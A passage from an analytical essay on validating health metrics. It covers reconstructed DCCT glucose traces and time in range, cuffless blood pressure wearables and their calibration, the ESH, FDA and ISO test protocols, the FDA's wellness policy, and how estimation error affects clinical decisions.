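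Data from some DCCT participants could provide a partial check. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes* (2022) reports that, decades later, these participants wore a CGM with a hidden display for an average of 11.9 days. If they also have an HbA1c result and a seven-point profile from around that time, researchers could reconstruct their glucose traces and compare them with the CGM readings. Their diabetes and its treatment had changed a great deal in 35 years, so close agreement would not establish how accurate the reconstructed traces are for 1985.

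### The argument for accepting the traces

The case for using the virtual DCCT as evidence about time in range has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A new trial as large and long as the DCCT, with CGMs throughout, is not feasible.
2. The DCCT's HbA1c values and glucose profiles contain enough information to estimate participants' time in range.
3. The relation between those measurements and a full glucose trace, learned from later CGM users, also held for people in the 1980s.
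4. Time in range from the virtual traces predicts complications about as well as HbA1c does.
5. Therefore, time in range from real sensors would have predicted them about as well, and future trials can use it as an outcome.

Kovatchev calls a new DCCT prohibitively slow and expensive, which is hard to dispute, and describes virtualizing the old one as "the next best thing we can do today". That is a good reason to attempt a reconstruction, but it is not evidence that the reconstruction is accurate.

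The recorded data are probably enough for average time in range in a large group, but not for lows. HbA1c revealed little about lows in the Swedish data, and because the profiles stop at bedtime, any nighttime lows in the virtual traces must come largely from the archive and the motifs.

Later CGM users may not be a good guide to patients in the 1980s. The fast-acting insulins that many people now take with meals reached the market after the trial ended, and the conventional group's time in range was below 40%. If the archive contains few people with such poor control on the older insulins, the researchers had to extrapolate. Applying PACD-Net to a clinic in Mali raises the same problem, although the clinic might later get sensors that could be used to check the estimates.

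The best-supported premise is that time in range predicts complications. Roy Beck and colleagues had already found this association without the traces, by counting the fingerstick readings in range, in *Validation of time in range as an outcome measure* (2019). Time in range from the seven-point profiles averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. For every 10 points less time in range, the rate of retinopathy progression was 64% higher, and the rate of microalbuminuria, an early sign of kidney damage, was 40% higher.

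The conclusion doesn't follow, however, even if all four premises are true. The traces were made partly from HbA1c, and that alone could explain why they predict complications as well as HbA1c does.

### Can a trace contain more than its inputs?

A crude reconstruction of time in range could predict complications without containing anything about patients' daily glucose patterns. In the four trials mentioned earlier, an HbA1c of 7% went with a time in range of about 70%, and 8% with about 50%. A simple formula could therefore give every DCCT participant a "virtual time in range" of 70% minus 20 points for each percentage point of HbA1c above 7%. This would rank the participants exactly as HbA1c does, in reverse, so it would predict their complications equally well.

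The general form of this objection is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the HbA1c values and profiles, $V$ the virtual trace and $D$ whether the participant develops a complication. The researchers compute $V$ from $X$, an archive of other people's data, and perhaps some random numbers. Provided that they don't use $D$ to build the traces,

$$I(V; D) \le I(X; D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If two participants had the same HbA1c values and profiles, the procedure can't tell them apart, even if one spent every night at 50 mg/dL. It may give them different traces, but the difference is random. The archive shows how glucose usually behaves, but it contains nothing about these two people.

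The limit applies to HbA1c and the profiles together, so the traces could still predict better than HbA1c alone. The profiles are the only other source of information about each participant, and Lachin, Bebu and colleagues (2022) measured how much they add in *Association of Estimated Time-in-Range Capillary Glucose Levels Versus HbA1c*. They again counted the fingersticks in range, but after they adjusted for HbA1c and other characteristics, each 10-point decrease in time in range was associated with only a 12% higher rate of retinopathy (95% confidence interval 0% to 26%). HbA1c remained a significant predictor in five of six adjusted analyses. They conclude that HbA1c largely explains the association between time in range and complications, and that it should remain the preferred outcome in trials.

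That result counts against the profiles more than against time in range itself. HbA1c reflects months of glucose, whereas each profile has seven readings from one day. When an analysis includes two related measurements, the noisier one tends to look redundant even if the quantity it measures matters. Real sensors measure time in range much better, and *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c* suggests that they capture something HbA1c misses. The paper also reports tentative evidence that swings in glucose raise the risk independently. If so, HbA1c misses information about those swings that the virtual traces can't recover.

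Defenders of the traces can accept the theorem and still argue that the traces are useful. Converting miles to kilometers adds no information, but it helps a driver whose speedometer shows kilometers. Doctors now see time in range on their screens, while the DCCT's results are in HbA1c. The virtual traces translate those results into time in range and give a rough estimate of the difference in risk associated with a 10-point difference in time in range. The theorem also only rules out a trace that outperforms the best possible use of its inputs. A trace that combines HbA1c with the profiles might still be a better summary than either alone, and researchers can analyze it with ordinary CGM software.

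This is a good defense of using the traces as a translation, but the translation must also be accurate, and the available estimates of average time in range disagree. The DCCT average was 41% when calculated from fingersticks. In the virtual traces, it was between 47% and 50%, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #3 Highlights* (2026), a report on a diabetes technology conference. The fingerstick figure is probably too low, since three of the seven readings were taken 90 minutes after a meal and none were taken at night. But no measurement from the trial can confirm the virtual figure. If a reconstruction overestimates everyone's time in range by the same amount, the risk associated with a 10-point difference is unaffected, but the risk estimated for a target such as 70% is wrong.

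The defense also doesn't support replacing HbA1c with time in range, a possibility raised in Pharmaceutical Technology. The virtual DCCT tested time-in-range estimates that incorporated HbA1c, but a future trial that used only sensors would measure time in range without it.

### Later uses of the traces

Researchers have continued to analyze the traces as though they were CGM data. William Horton of the University of Virginia presented results on heart disease at the conference in March 2026. In the original DCCT data, an HbA1c 1.44 points higher was associated with a 29% higher rate of cardiovascular events. In the virtual traces, Horton found almost the same increase when time in range was 18 points lower, and when time in tight range was 15 points lower.

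These figures are what we would expect if the traces mostly restate HbA1c. Eighteen points of time in range for 1.44 points of HbA1c is a ratio of 12.5 to 1, the same as Vigersky and McMahon's. The average glucose in the traces was 190 mg/dL for participants without cardiovascular events and 197 mg/dL for those with them. Shah and colleagues' formula converts these to an HbA1c of 8.1% and 8.3%, close to the participants' actual averages of 8.2% and 8.4%. Accurate traces would show the same agreement, so the agreement isn't evidence of a fault, but it doesn't support the claim that the traces capture anything beyond HbA1c.

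Mohammadreza Ganji, a doctoral student at the university, used the traces to test the Glycemia Risk Index, a score that combines high and low glucose. Researchers had previously validated the score only against clinicians' ratings. Ganji found that it correlated significantly with complications and was about as informative as time in range or HbA1c, according to the University of Virginia's *Announcing the 2025 Breakthrough T1D* (2025). The information argument applies here too, since the score, time in range and HbA1c all come from the same records.

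Bilal and colleagues' analysis of severe lows is more interesting, because HbA1c is a poor indicator of lows. Time below range and similar metrics from the traces were strongly associated with severe lows in the following 90 days. The association can't come from overnight readings, so it probably reflects lows in the daytime profiles and the generally lower glucose of some participants. But time below range was a poor warning for individuals. At a cutoff of 6%, only 13% of positive results were followed by a severe low.

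Su, Han and Su (2026), in *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c*, review evidence that glucose swings damage the eye independently of average glucose. They cite a 2025 analysis of the virtual DCCT by Lobo and colleagues, in which time in range and time in tight range were about as strongly associated with retinopathy as HbA1c. They state that the data are virtual but present them alongside studies of real sensors. Because the virtual traces were made from HbA1c, they can't serve as independent evidence that sensors detect something HbA1c misses.

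Studies with real sensors can supply that evidence. Su and colleagues also cite a study of 808 adults with type 1 diabetes in which some of the associations between time in range and complications remained after adjustment for HbA1c. It measured glucose and complications at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Horton pointed to FACULTY, a French study now underway that links CGM records from about 70,000 people to national health insurance claims. It will use sensor-recorded time in range and track who later develops heart disease, eye damage or kidney damage.

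## Personal calibration and the case of cuffless blood pressure

Researchers built the virtual DCCT traces partly from HbA1c, which made it hard to tell how much information the traces added beyond HbA1c itself. A simpler version of this problem arises with watches and rings that estimate blood pressure. Most of them need a reading from an ordinary arm cuff before they give estimates, a step called personal calibration. If a watch later shows a pressure close to the cuff's, it may have tracked the wearer's blood pressure or just repeated the calibration reading.

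### How light becomes a blood pressure reading

Blood pressure has two values, both in millimeters of mercury (mmHg). Systolic pressure is the peak during each heartbeat, and diastolic pressure is the low point between beats. An arm cuff measures them by squeezing the artery until blood stops flowing and then slowly releasing the pressure.

A cuffless watch shines light into the skin and records how much comes back, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). Blood absorbs light, so the signal rises and falls as each heartbeat changes the volume of blood under the sensor. A model then estimates pressure from the shape or timing of these pulses. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the pulses also depend on how stiff and tense the arteries are, how well the sensor touches the skin, and whether the wearer is moving. The British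 and Irish Hypertension Society (BIHS), in *Validation of Cuffless Blood Pressure (BP) Devices* (2025), adds skin color, room temperature, pregnancy, heart disease and blood pressure drugs.

The physics of pulse speed shows why a cuff reading helps. Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm*, give the two equations behind one Japanese wristband:

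$$v=\sqrt{\frac{Eh}{2r\rho}}, \qquad E = E_0\,e^{\alpha P}$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the pulse travels along an artery with radius $r$ and wall thickness $h$, and $\rho$ is the density of blood. The wall's stiffness, $E$, rises with the pressure, $P$, at a rate set by the constant $\alpha$. Solving for pressure gives

$$P = \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln v \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{E_0 h}{2r\rho}$$

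The last term differs from person to person, and a watch can't measure it. A single cuff reading $P_0$, taken when the pulse speed is $v_0$, removes the term:

$$P = P_0 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{v}{v_0}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.017 per mmHg, a pulse that travels 9% faster than at calibration means the pressure is about 10 mmHg higher. But this holds only while the artery stays the same. If cold or stress makes the wall 10% stiffer at the same pressure, the watch will overestimate the pressure by 5.6 mmHg.

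An error in the cuff reading also carries over into every estimate until the next calibration, so if the cuff reads 8 mmHg too high, the estimates will be 8 mmHg too high as well. Cohen and Brady (2025), in *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the American Heart Association's statement on these devices, therefore stress the accuracy of the cuff, the user's skill with it and how often she recalibrates. Some devices skip the cuff and adjust for the user's age, height and weight instead, as the Japanese wristband does.

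### Three references and their burdens

In the traditional reference method, two trained observers listen to the artery with stethoscopes as a cuff deflates and note the pressures at which the sounds begin and end. In *Assessment of photoplethysmography-based blood pressure determinations* (van Vliet, Aalberts and colleagues, 2025), the observers repeated any measurement on which they differed by more than 4 mmHg. The method takes staff time and requires the patient to sit still, so it can't track blood pressure during sleep or through an ordinary day.

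A 24-hour monitor is a cuff that inflates automatically, usually every 30 minutes. It can record the fall in pressure that most people have during sleep. People with little or no fall have a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. But the cuff is uncomfortable, and Hongyo and colleagues note that it can wake patients and so raise the pressure it is supposed to record. Eight of their 92 patients had too few valid readings from the night.

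The nightly fall in blood pressure also often differs between tests. *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* cites a finding that only half of patients showed the same pattern, normal or reduced, when they repeated the 24-hour test. Some of that difference is probably real variation from night to night, so a ring worn on the same night as the cuff could still agree with it.

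An arterial line, a thin tube inside an artery, records the pressure of every beat. It is the most direct of the three methods and the most invasive. Doctors mainly use it in operating rooms and intensive care, where patients differ greatly from the people who buy smart rings.

### A device that measures nothing

A hypothetical watch has a dead sensor and, for a month after setup, displays the cuff reading its user entered. Researchers test it on a large group of people whose blood pressures have changed since setup by a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg.

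If person $i$ had a pressure of $c_i$ at calibration and $c_i + d_i$ at the test, the watch's error is $-d_i$. Its errors therefore average zero, with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg. ISO 81060-2, the main standard for automatic cuffs, allows an average error of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg, so the watch stays within both limits without measuring anything. It narrowly misses the standard's second criterion, which uses each person's average error and allows a standard deviation of only 6.95 mmHg when the overall average is zero.

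The other usual figures look good too. If the calibration readings have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg across the group, the watch's estimates have a correlation of $15/\sqrt{15^2+7^2}$, or 0.91, with the reference, and an R² of 0.82. Both are high because blood pressure differs far more between people than it has changed within each person, and the cuff has already recorded the differences between people. Testing on new patients, which catches many flaws in glucose models, does not help here because every new patient also has a calibration reading.

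The limits make more sense for cuffs. A cuff takes a new measurement each time without relying on a stored value, so accuracy on one occasion is good evidence of accuracy on the next. *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results* notes that some companies nevertheless sell cuffless devices as validated under protocols meant for cuffs. *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit* describes a prototype whose two models both met the limits, but warns against calling such a device accurate on that basis. *Advancements and challenges in blood pressure monitoring using pulse wave propagation* reanalyzed earlier results and found the limits insufficient on their own, even for readings at rest.

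A better test compares the device with the dead watch on the same people:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the device}}{\text{mean squared error of the baseline}}$$

The dead watch scores zero. A working watch with an error of 5 mmHg scores 1 − 25/49, or 0.49. A watch with no bias and an error of 7.5 mmHg would still be within the limits of 5 and 8 but would score −0.15, so its owner would get more accurate estimates by reusing her cuff reading.

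The baseline should also include age and sex, because they can improve on a cuff reading without any sensor. Suppose the 7 mmHg error comes from chance in the calibration reading, perhaps because some people were nervous that day, and that usual pressures among people of the same age and sex have a standard deviation of 13 mmHg. The best guess at a person's usual pressure then lies 22% of the way from their reading toward the average for their group. This lowers the typical error from 7 mmHg to 6.2. A model that takes age and sex as inputs can learn the same adjustment and appear to beat the dead watch without using the light signal. *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) calls demographic variables a critical factor that studies often overlook.

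For a device that uses no cuff reading, the trivial baseline is the average pressure of people with the same age, sex and build. This baseline is much easier to beat, and a simple test at rest can identify a device that does no better. In the invented group, guessing the average would give errors with a standard deviation near 13 mmHg, well over the limit of 8 mmHg.

### The six European tests

A working group of the European Society of Hypertension (ESH) set out six tests in *European Society of Hypertension recommendations for the validation of cuffless blood pressure* (2023). The tests apply to devices that give a reading on demand or at intervals, typically every 30 to 60 minutes. The tests a device needs depend on whether it requires calibration, takes readings automatically and works in more than one position. The last column of the table is an inference about the dead watch.

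| Test | Question | Failure it catches | Dead watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Are readings at rest accurate? | Wrong values from the start | Passes |
| Device position | Do readings hold when the sensor moves up or down? | Mistaking arm height for blood pressure | Passes |
| Treatment | Does the device record the fall after treatment? | Missing a drug's effect | Fails |
| Awake/asleep | Does it record the change between day and night? | Missing a normal or an absent nightly fall | Fails |
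| Exercise | Does it record the rise during exertion? | Missing high pressures | Fails |
| Recalibration | Is it still accurate when the next calibration is due? | Calibration that goes out of date | Passes if the users' pressures have drifted little |

The position test matters because blood has weight. Lowering the wrist by 20 cm raises the pressure in its arteries by about 15 mmHg but doesn't change the pressure at the heart, which is what doctors care about. A watch that doesn't correct for this could show high blood pressure in someone whose arm is hanging at her side. A watch that always shows the same reading would pass this test, because arm position doesn't affect what it shows.

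Three separate tests of change are useful because a device could pass one of them for the wrong reason. Exercise raises both heart rate and blood pressure, and sleep lowers both, so a watch that only tracked heart rate might do well in either test. The treatment test is harder to pass by tracking heart rate, because many blood pressure drugs barely change it.

A watch could also pass a test of the nightly fall in blood pressure using only the time of day. Suppose it deducted 15 mmHg from everyone's systolic pressure at bedtime, and people's true falls averaged 15 mmHg with a standard deviation of 7. Its errors would then have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7, within the limits of 5 and 8. The version of the test that Hongyo and colleagues used also requires a correlation of at least 0.70 between the falls recorded by the device and by the cuff. A fixed deduction can't meet that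 requirement because it is the same for everyone.

For automatic wearables that need calibration, the ESH group recommends doing the awake/asleep test first and continuing only if the device passes. According to BIHS, no cuffless device had gone through the full set of tests by November 2025, and many manufacturers consider them impractical and stricter than the rules for cuffs. BIHS itself criticizes current protocols for often leaving out important differences between users, such as age, skin color and medication.

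### The FDA draft and the ISO standard

The US regulator's proposal is shorter. The FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), a draft guidance issued on January 23, 2026, recommends up to three tests:

- A static test checks readings at rest soon after setup.
- A stability test checks them again over the period for which the maker says the calibration lasts. For a 28-day period, researchers would test on day 1, around day 14 and on day 28, at varying times of day if possible.
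- A change test checks them after the user's pressure has risen or fallen. It applies to devices that rely on a cuff reading and to those that rely on personal details such as age.

Makers should compare devices that take occasional readings with cuff readings by trained observers, and continuous devices with an arterial line. The FDA recommends at least 85 participants aged 21 to 50, with at least 30% male, at least 30% female and at least 25% in each of three skin tone groups. It typically recommends another 85 for each special population the maker wants to include, such as people over 50, pregnant women or people with an irregular heartbeat. Since high blood pressure is most common in older people, most makers will presumably want to include people over 50 and so need at least 170 participants.

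The device must meet the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg separately in each test, so good results at rest can't make up for poor ones after a change. The draft also adopts the cuff standard's second criterion, in which the maximum allowed standard deviation depends on the average error.

In the change test, at least 30% of the systolic readings should be 15 mmHg or more above the calibration value, and another 30% at least 15 mmHg below it. The dead watch's errors would therefore have a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{0.6 \times 15^2}$, or 11.6 mmHg, so it would clearly fail.

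The diastolic test is less secure. It requires changes of only 10 mmHg, so the minimum for the dead watch is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 10^2}$, or 7.7 mmHg, just under the limit of 8. The watch would probably still fail, because many changes would exceed 10 mmHg, the second criterion also applies, and the FDA would score only people whose pressure changed enough. But a real device that recorded only a small part of each diastolic change could pass comfortably. Requiring makers to report the error of the calibration value itself would close this gap, but the draft does not do so.

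Researchers can produce blood pressure changes deliberately or wait for natural ones. The FDA notes that natural changes are often closer to everyday use but harder to obtain in a study.

The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in March 2026 and appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, although the agency describes the recommendations as its current review practice.

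The international standard for these devices, ISO 81060-7, is also unfinished. According to ISO's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2026), a ballot on the second committee draft opened on August 19, 2026. The standard will cover devices with and without calibration, patients of all ages, and uses from home readings to 24-hour monitoring and exercise tests. A separate standard from 2022, ISO 81060-3, already covers continuous monitors.

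### Two wristbands tested against cuffs

Van Vliet and colleagues tested the CardioWatch 287-2 wristband on patients at a Dutch hospital. Its model combines features of the light signal with demographic data and three cuff readings taken at the start. In the longer part of the study, 150 patients wore the wristband for 28 days and measured their blood pressure with a cuff at home each day, which produced 4,037 pairs of readings.

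The average systolic error was 3.8 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 4.5. These are probably absolute errors, because the paper uses that term for similar figures from its 24-hour monitoring. The limits of 5 mmHg for the mean and 8 for the standard deviation apply to signed errors. The wristband still meets them, because the bias can't exceed the average absolute error, and the standard deviation of the signed errors can't exceed the RMSE, which is $\sqrt{3.84^2 + 4.46^2}$, or 5.9 mmHg.

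However, an RMSE of 5.9 mmHg doesn't show that the light signal contributed anything. If the patients' daily cuff readings typically stayed within 5.9 mmHg of their calibration values, a watch that only repeated those values would have done equally well. Van Vliet and colleagues could settle this with their existing data, which include both the first cuff readings and the daily ones.

On day 28, just before recalibration was due, two observers measured the blood pressure of 85 of the patients. The systolic RMSE was about 4 mmHg, lower than over the whole month. This suggests little drift, but the patients were back in the hospital where they had calibrated the band, and that setting also favors a device that only repeats its calibration reading.

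The sleep results are stronger evidence that the band tracks changes in blood pressure. Forty other patients wore the band and a 24-hour cuff together. The average error in the change between waking and sleeping systolic pressure was 2.4 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 2.4 mmHg and an RMSE of 3.4 mmHg. Subtracting a fixed amount at bedtime could match that accuracy only if almost everyone's pressure fell by the same amount, but the fall varies widely. For a patient with a daytime pressure of 140 mmHg, the categories that van Vliet and colleagues used range from no fall to a fall of more than 28 mmHg.

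Hongyo and colleagues tested the Japanese wristband, which uses no cuff calibration, on outpatients in Osaka who were taking blood pressure drugs. Of the 92 who enrolled, 78 completed the study, with an average age of 70. They wore the band and a 24-hour cuff on the same arm. The band met all three conditions of the awake/asleep test for both systolic and diastolic pressure, including the correlation of 0.70. This held whether the analysis used only readings taken while the arm was still or also included readings from light activity.

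The model was trained on 953 recordings of people sitting and 150 of people walking on a treadmill, but none of people sleeping, so it had no examples of a typical nightly fall in blood pressure. That makes the result more convincing, though the model could still have learned that a slower pulse usually goes with a lower pressure. A correlation of 0.70 also means the band's estimates account for only about half of the variation in nightly falls between patients.

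The band's maker, Arblet, employs some of the paper's authors. The company calculated the band's estimates without seeing the cuff readings, and a university department then matched the two and did the statistics. This prevented the company from adjusting the estimates to fit the readings, but a study independent of the company would still be useful.

We can learn little from either study about people with dark skin. In the 28-day group, 92% of the patients had skin in the lightest two of six classes, and none had skin in the darkest two. Hongyo and colleagues excluded people whose skin was too dark for a reliable signal. Van Vliet and colleagues replaced 13 patients because most of their data from the band were unusable or lost, so the results may not apply to buyers with similarly weak signals.

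Neither study design separates the sensor's contribution from that of the other information the model uses. *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (2026) tests this more directly by adding the light signal and other wearable data to a common core model to see what each contributes. It also measures how much the estimates depend on a recent cuff reading. Because it reuses existing datasets many times, its findings need confirmation in new patients.

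### The medical societies and the makers

The American Heart Association is unconvinced that cuffless devices are ready. Cohen and Brady write that the devices' accuracy and clinical usefulness remain uncertain and that most validation takes place immediately after calibration, with the user at rest. They call the advantages theoretical, including readings during sleep and for children who can't tolerate a cuff. They advise checking a device's validation before using it in a clinic, even if the FDA has cleared it.

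Parati, Ochoa and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices*, a statement from groups within the European Society of Cardiology. They see more promise, such as better detection of high blood pressure at night and cheaper screening in poorer countries, but do not recommend basing clinical decisions on the devices until the evidence of accuracy improves.

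The FDA cleared Hilo, a cuffless monitor from the Swiss company Aktiia, for sale without a prescription in July 2025, according to Orrick's *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025). Yesil's *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* reported in October 2026 that the FDA had cleared a ring that needs no manual calibration. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)*, a review of 63 sources, cautions that a clearance covers a particular product and use and doesn't establish accuracy for everyone.

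The American Heart Association had predicted that ISO 81060-7 would rely on laboratory tests of people who are awake and leave out sleep and drug treatment. In *Letter to the Editor* (February 2026), Alpert, Sola and Friedman make a reasonable case for that approach from the device makers' side. Sola works for Aktiia, and Friedman has consulted for it and other companies in the field. The three argue that laboratory protocols have been the basis for verifying automatic monitors for almost four decades, and that tens of millions of devices have reached the market this way with an "unquestionably positive benefit–risk ratio".

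A laboratory test is cheaper and easier to repeat than a night of monitoring, and a requirement that no company can afford to meet would leave doctors with no data. But the four decades of experience come mainly from cuffs, which can't repeat an old reading. Alpert and colleagues say the new standard will adapt and strengthen the older methods for cuffless devices, but ISO's confidentiality rules prevent them from giving details. How well the standard works for these devices will depend largely on whether it includes large changes in pressure. Researchers can produce such changes in a laboratory, as the FDA's draft recommends, so testing them doesn't require overnight monitoring.

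As a compromise, BIHS proposes first testing a device against a reference in about 40 people. If the agreement is good enough, clinics would use the device alongside normal care for about 400 more people, which would supply data across skin tones, ages, drugs and temperatures.

### Blood pressure as a wellness feature

Some products can avoid FDA device review altogether. A dispute over whether blood pressure estimates qualify began in July 2025, when the FDA warned Whoop, a Boston company, that it was selling such a feature without authorization. Whoop's wristband gives a daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure based on heart rate and blood flow during sleep. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025) reports the agency's view that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low pressure. According to Mondaq's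 *FDA warning letter reminds industry that wellness claims only go so far*, the agency also said the function was not low-risk, because a wrong reading could seriously harm someone. The FDA gave little weight to Whoop's disclaimers, since it had evidence of people using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

Whoop replied that the feature was meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle, not to diagnose or cure anything. Six months later, the FDA largely accepted this position in *General Wellness* (2026), a policy issued on January 6. A wearable that estimates blood pressure can now count as a low-risk wellness product, which the agency doesn't review as a medical device, if it meets several conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), the maker must not intend the product to diagnose or treat a disease or to replace an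 authorized device, and the product must not prompt specific clinical action. Any values that resemble clinical ones must be validated.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, defended the change as a way to give companies and investors predictability. For products that don't claim to be medical grade, he said, "let's let the market decide" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*). The agency updated the policy without public input. *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026) quotes two physicians who were unconcerned about the change. Jorge Nieva saw no need for the federal government to regulate fitness trackers, and Thomas Kingsley thought the policy mostly matched how the agency already treated such products.

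Makary's argument works best when buyers can judge a product for themselves. They can check a step counter by counting their own steps, but a buyer whose watch shows 125 mmHg when her true pressure has risen to 145 will usually feel nothing, so she won't know to complain. The FDA objected in 2025 that people were using the feature to monitor hypertension, and that objection still applies when the product is labeled "wellness".

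The requirement for validated values could offer some protection, depending on what counts as validation. The FDA wrote its stability and change tests for companies seeking authorization, which a wellness product doesn't need. A company could therefore validate its feature with a test at rest soon after calibration, which even a watch that only repeated its calibration reading would pass. Whoop says it trained its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature*. The size of the training set doesn't show that the model can detect changes in blood pressure, because a model can learn from that data that most people's pressure stays close to its earlier value.

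BIHS proposes a different boundary, under which a wellness product would show no values in mmHg. A device that flags possible high blood pressure, as Apple's alerts do without personal calibration, would need evidence of how often its warnings are right. The user would then confirm a warning with a week of cuff readings or a 24-hour monitor. Only a device tested against a validated cuff, including for drift, could show numbers for use in medical decisions.

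The FDA closed the Whoop case in June 2026. Its letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), cites changes the company made to the feature and its labeling. The feature remains on sale, and MedTech Dive describes the agency's January policy as a change of stance.

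## From error figures to clinical decisions

The FDA objected to Whoop's blood pressure feature because of how people might use its estimates. An error that is harmless in one decision can be dangerous in another, so error figures alone can't settle whether a doctor should act on an estimate. The usual argument for acting on one has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The estimate agrees with the reference device.
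2. The device's metric predicts patients' health.
3. Therefore, doctors can use the estimate to guide treatment.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is true only for particular patients and a particular size of error. PACD-Net agrees with a sensor to within about 5 percentage points on average among REPLACE-BG participants, but a clinic whose patients inject insulin can't assume the same level of agreement.

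The second premise is well supported for time in range, but two associations don't guarantee a third. Take time above range, and let $a$ be the correlation between the estimate and the sensor's figure, and $b$ the correlation between the sensor's figure and later eye damage. The correlation between the estimate and eye damage can then lie anywhere in the interval

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

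With $a$ at 0.8 and $b$ at 0.4, that interval runs from −0.23 to 0.87. If the model's errors are unrelated to eye damage, the correlation is $ab$, or 0.32. But they may be related. Patients rarely test at night, so a model will tend to underestimate time above range in people whose glucose is high mainly at night. If high glucose did more harm at night than by day, the estimates would be furthest below the truth in the patients at greatest risk.

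Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires evidence that treating patients according to the metric makes them healthier. Predicting complications isn't enough, because age predicts them too and can't be changed by treatment. The DCCT provided such evidence for intensive insulin treatment, in which patients adjusted their doses using actual fingerstick readings, but it didn't test doses based on an estimate of time in range.

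Treatment can also make the estimate disagree with the device. Suppose a new drug reduces the peaks after meals, and the patient tests only before meals. Her time in range rises, but her fingerstick readings stay the same. The network's estimate therefore does not improve, and her doctor might stop a drug that was working.

A good validation study can show only that the estimate is probably within a known distance of what the reference device would have recorded. Whether that is close enough depends on the decision. Doctors and health services could use an estimate of time in range to describe a population, screen for patients who need a closer look, track one patient over time, or adjust insulin.

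The calculations below assume a model with normally distributed errors that average zero at every true value and have a standard deviation of 6 points. This model is slightly more accurate than PACD-Net's published results imply, and the calculations leave out shrinkage, which would make patients with poor control look better than they are.

### Describing a population

Random errors largely cancel in an average. For 400 patients, they add an uncertainty of only $6/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.3 points, to the average time in range. A health service could use the estimates to compare clinics or track its own results from year to year if it had borrowed enough sensors to check for bias, which doesn't cancel.

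Counts of patients at the extremes are less reliable. If true time in range averages 63% with a standard deviation of 13 points, as in REPLACE-BG, 3.8% of patients spend less than 40% of their time in range. Because the estimates are more spread out than the true values, 5.4% of them fall below 40%. The service would overcount its worst-controlled patients by about 40%, even though its average was right.

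### Screening

Sorting individuals by the 70% target is harder. A patient whose true value is 65% has a 20% chance of being overestimated by at least 5 points and so appearing to meet the target.

| True time in range | Chance that the estimate is 70% or higher |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 65% | 20% |
| 69% | 43% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 80% | 95% |

In a group like REPLACE-BG, the estimates would put about one patient in eight on the wrong side of the target. Most of these patients would be close to the target, where the mistake matters least, but a doctor can't tell from a single estimate whether a patient is one of them.

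A clinic can allow for the error by choosing a different cutoff for screening than for treatment. Suppose it has a few sensors and wants to find every patient below 50%. If it lends a sensor to anyone with an estimate below 50%, it will miss a patient truly at 45% one time in five. Raising the cutoff to 60% gives every patient truly below 50% at least a 95% chance of getting a sensor. About 42% of patients would then wear one, although only 16% are truly below 50%. The others would wear a sensor on the arm for two weeks unnecessarily, but no patient's treatment would change until the sensor had confirmed the problem.

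This is probably the best use of the networks for individual patients, but it requires some sensors, and the cutoff has to come from error figures for patients like the clinic's own.

### Tracking one patient

A doctor changes a patient's treatment and compares her estimates from before and after. Both estimates contain errors. If each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the error in the change has a standard deviation of

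$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If two estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 6 points, the error in the change between them has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. A patient who has improved by 5 points then has a 28% chance of appearing to get worse, and a patient who hasn't changed has the same chance of appearing to improve by 5 points or more. The estimated change would have to exceed about 17 points for the doctor to be reasonably confident, at the usual 95% level, that it was real.

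If the errors are similar at both visits, much of this uncertainty disappears. A meter that reads 5% high or a habit of testing mainly after meals will lower both estimates by a similar amount. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors, the error in the change falls to 3.8 points. Detecting a 5-point change at the 95% level would require a correlation of about 0.91. Researchers could measure the correlation by testing a network on several fortnights from each patient.

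Errors that change between visits don't cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The patient may have bought a new meter, or may be testing more often because her doctor was worried. The treatment may also act at hours when she never tests. If a new bedtime insulin raises her time in range from 50% to 80% during a six-hour night, her overall figure rises by 7.5 points. The network has to infer that improvement from her daytime readings, and if it can't, it will understate the change between visits by 7.5 points.

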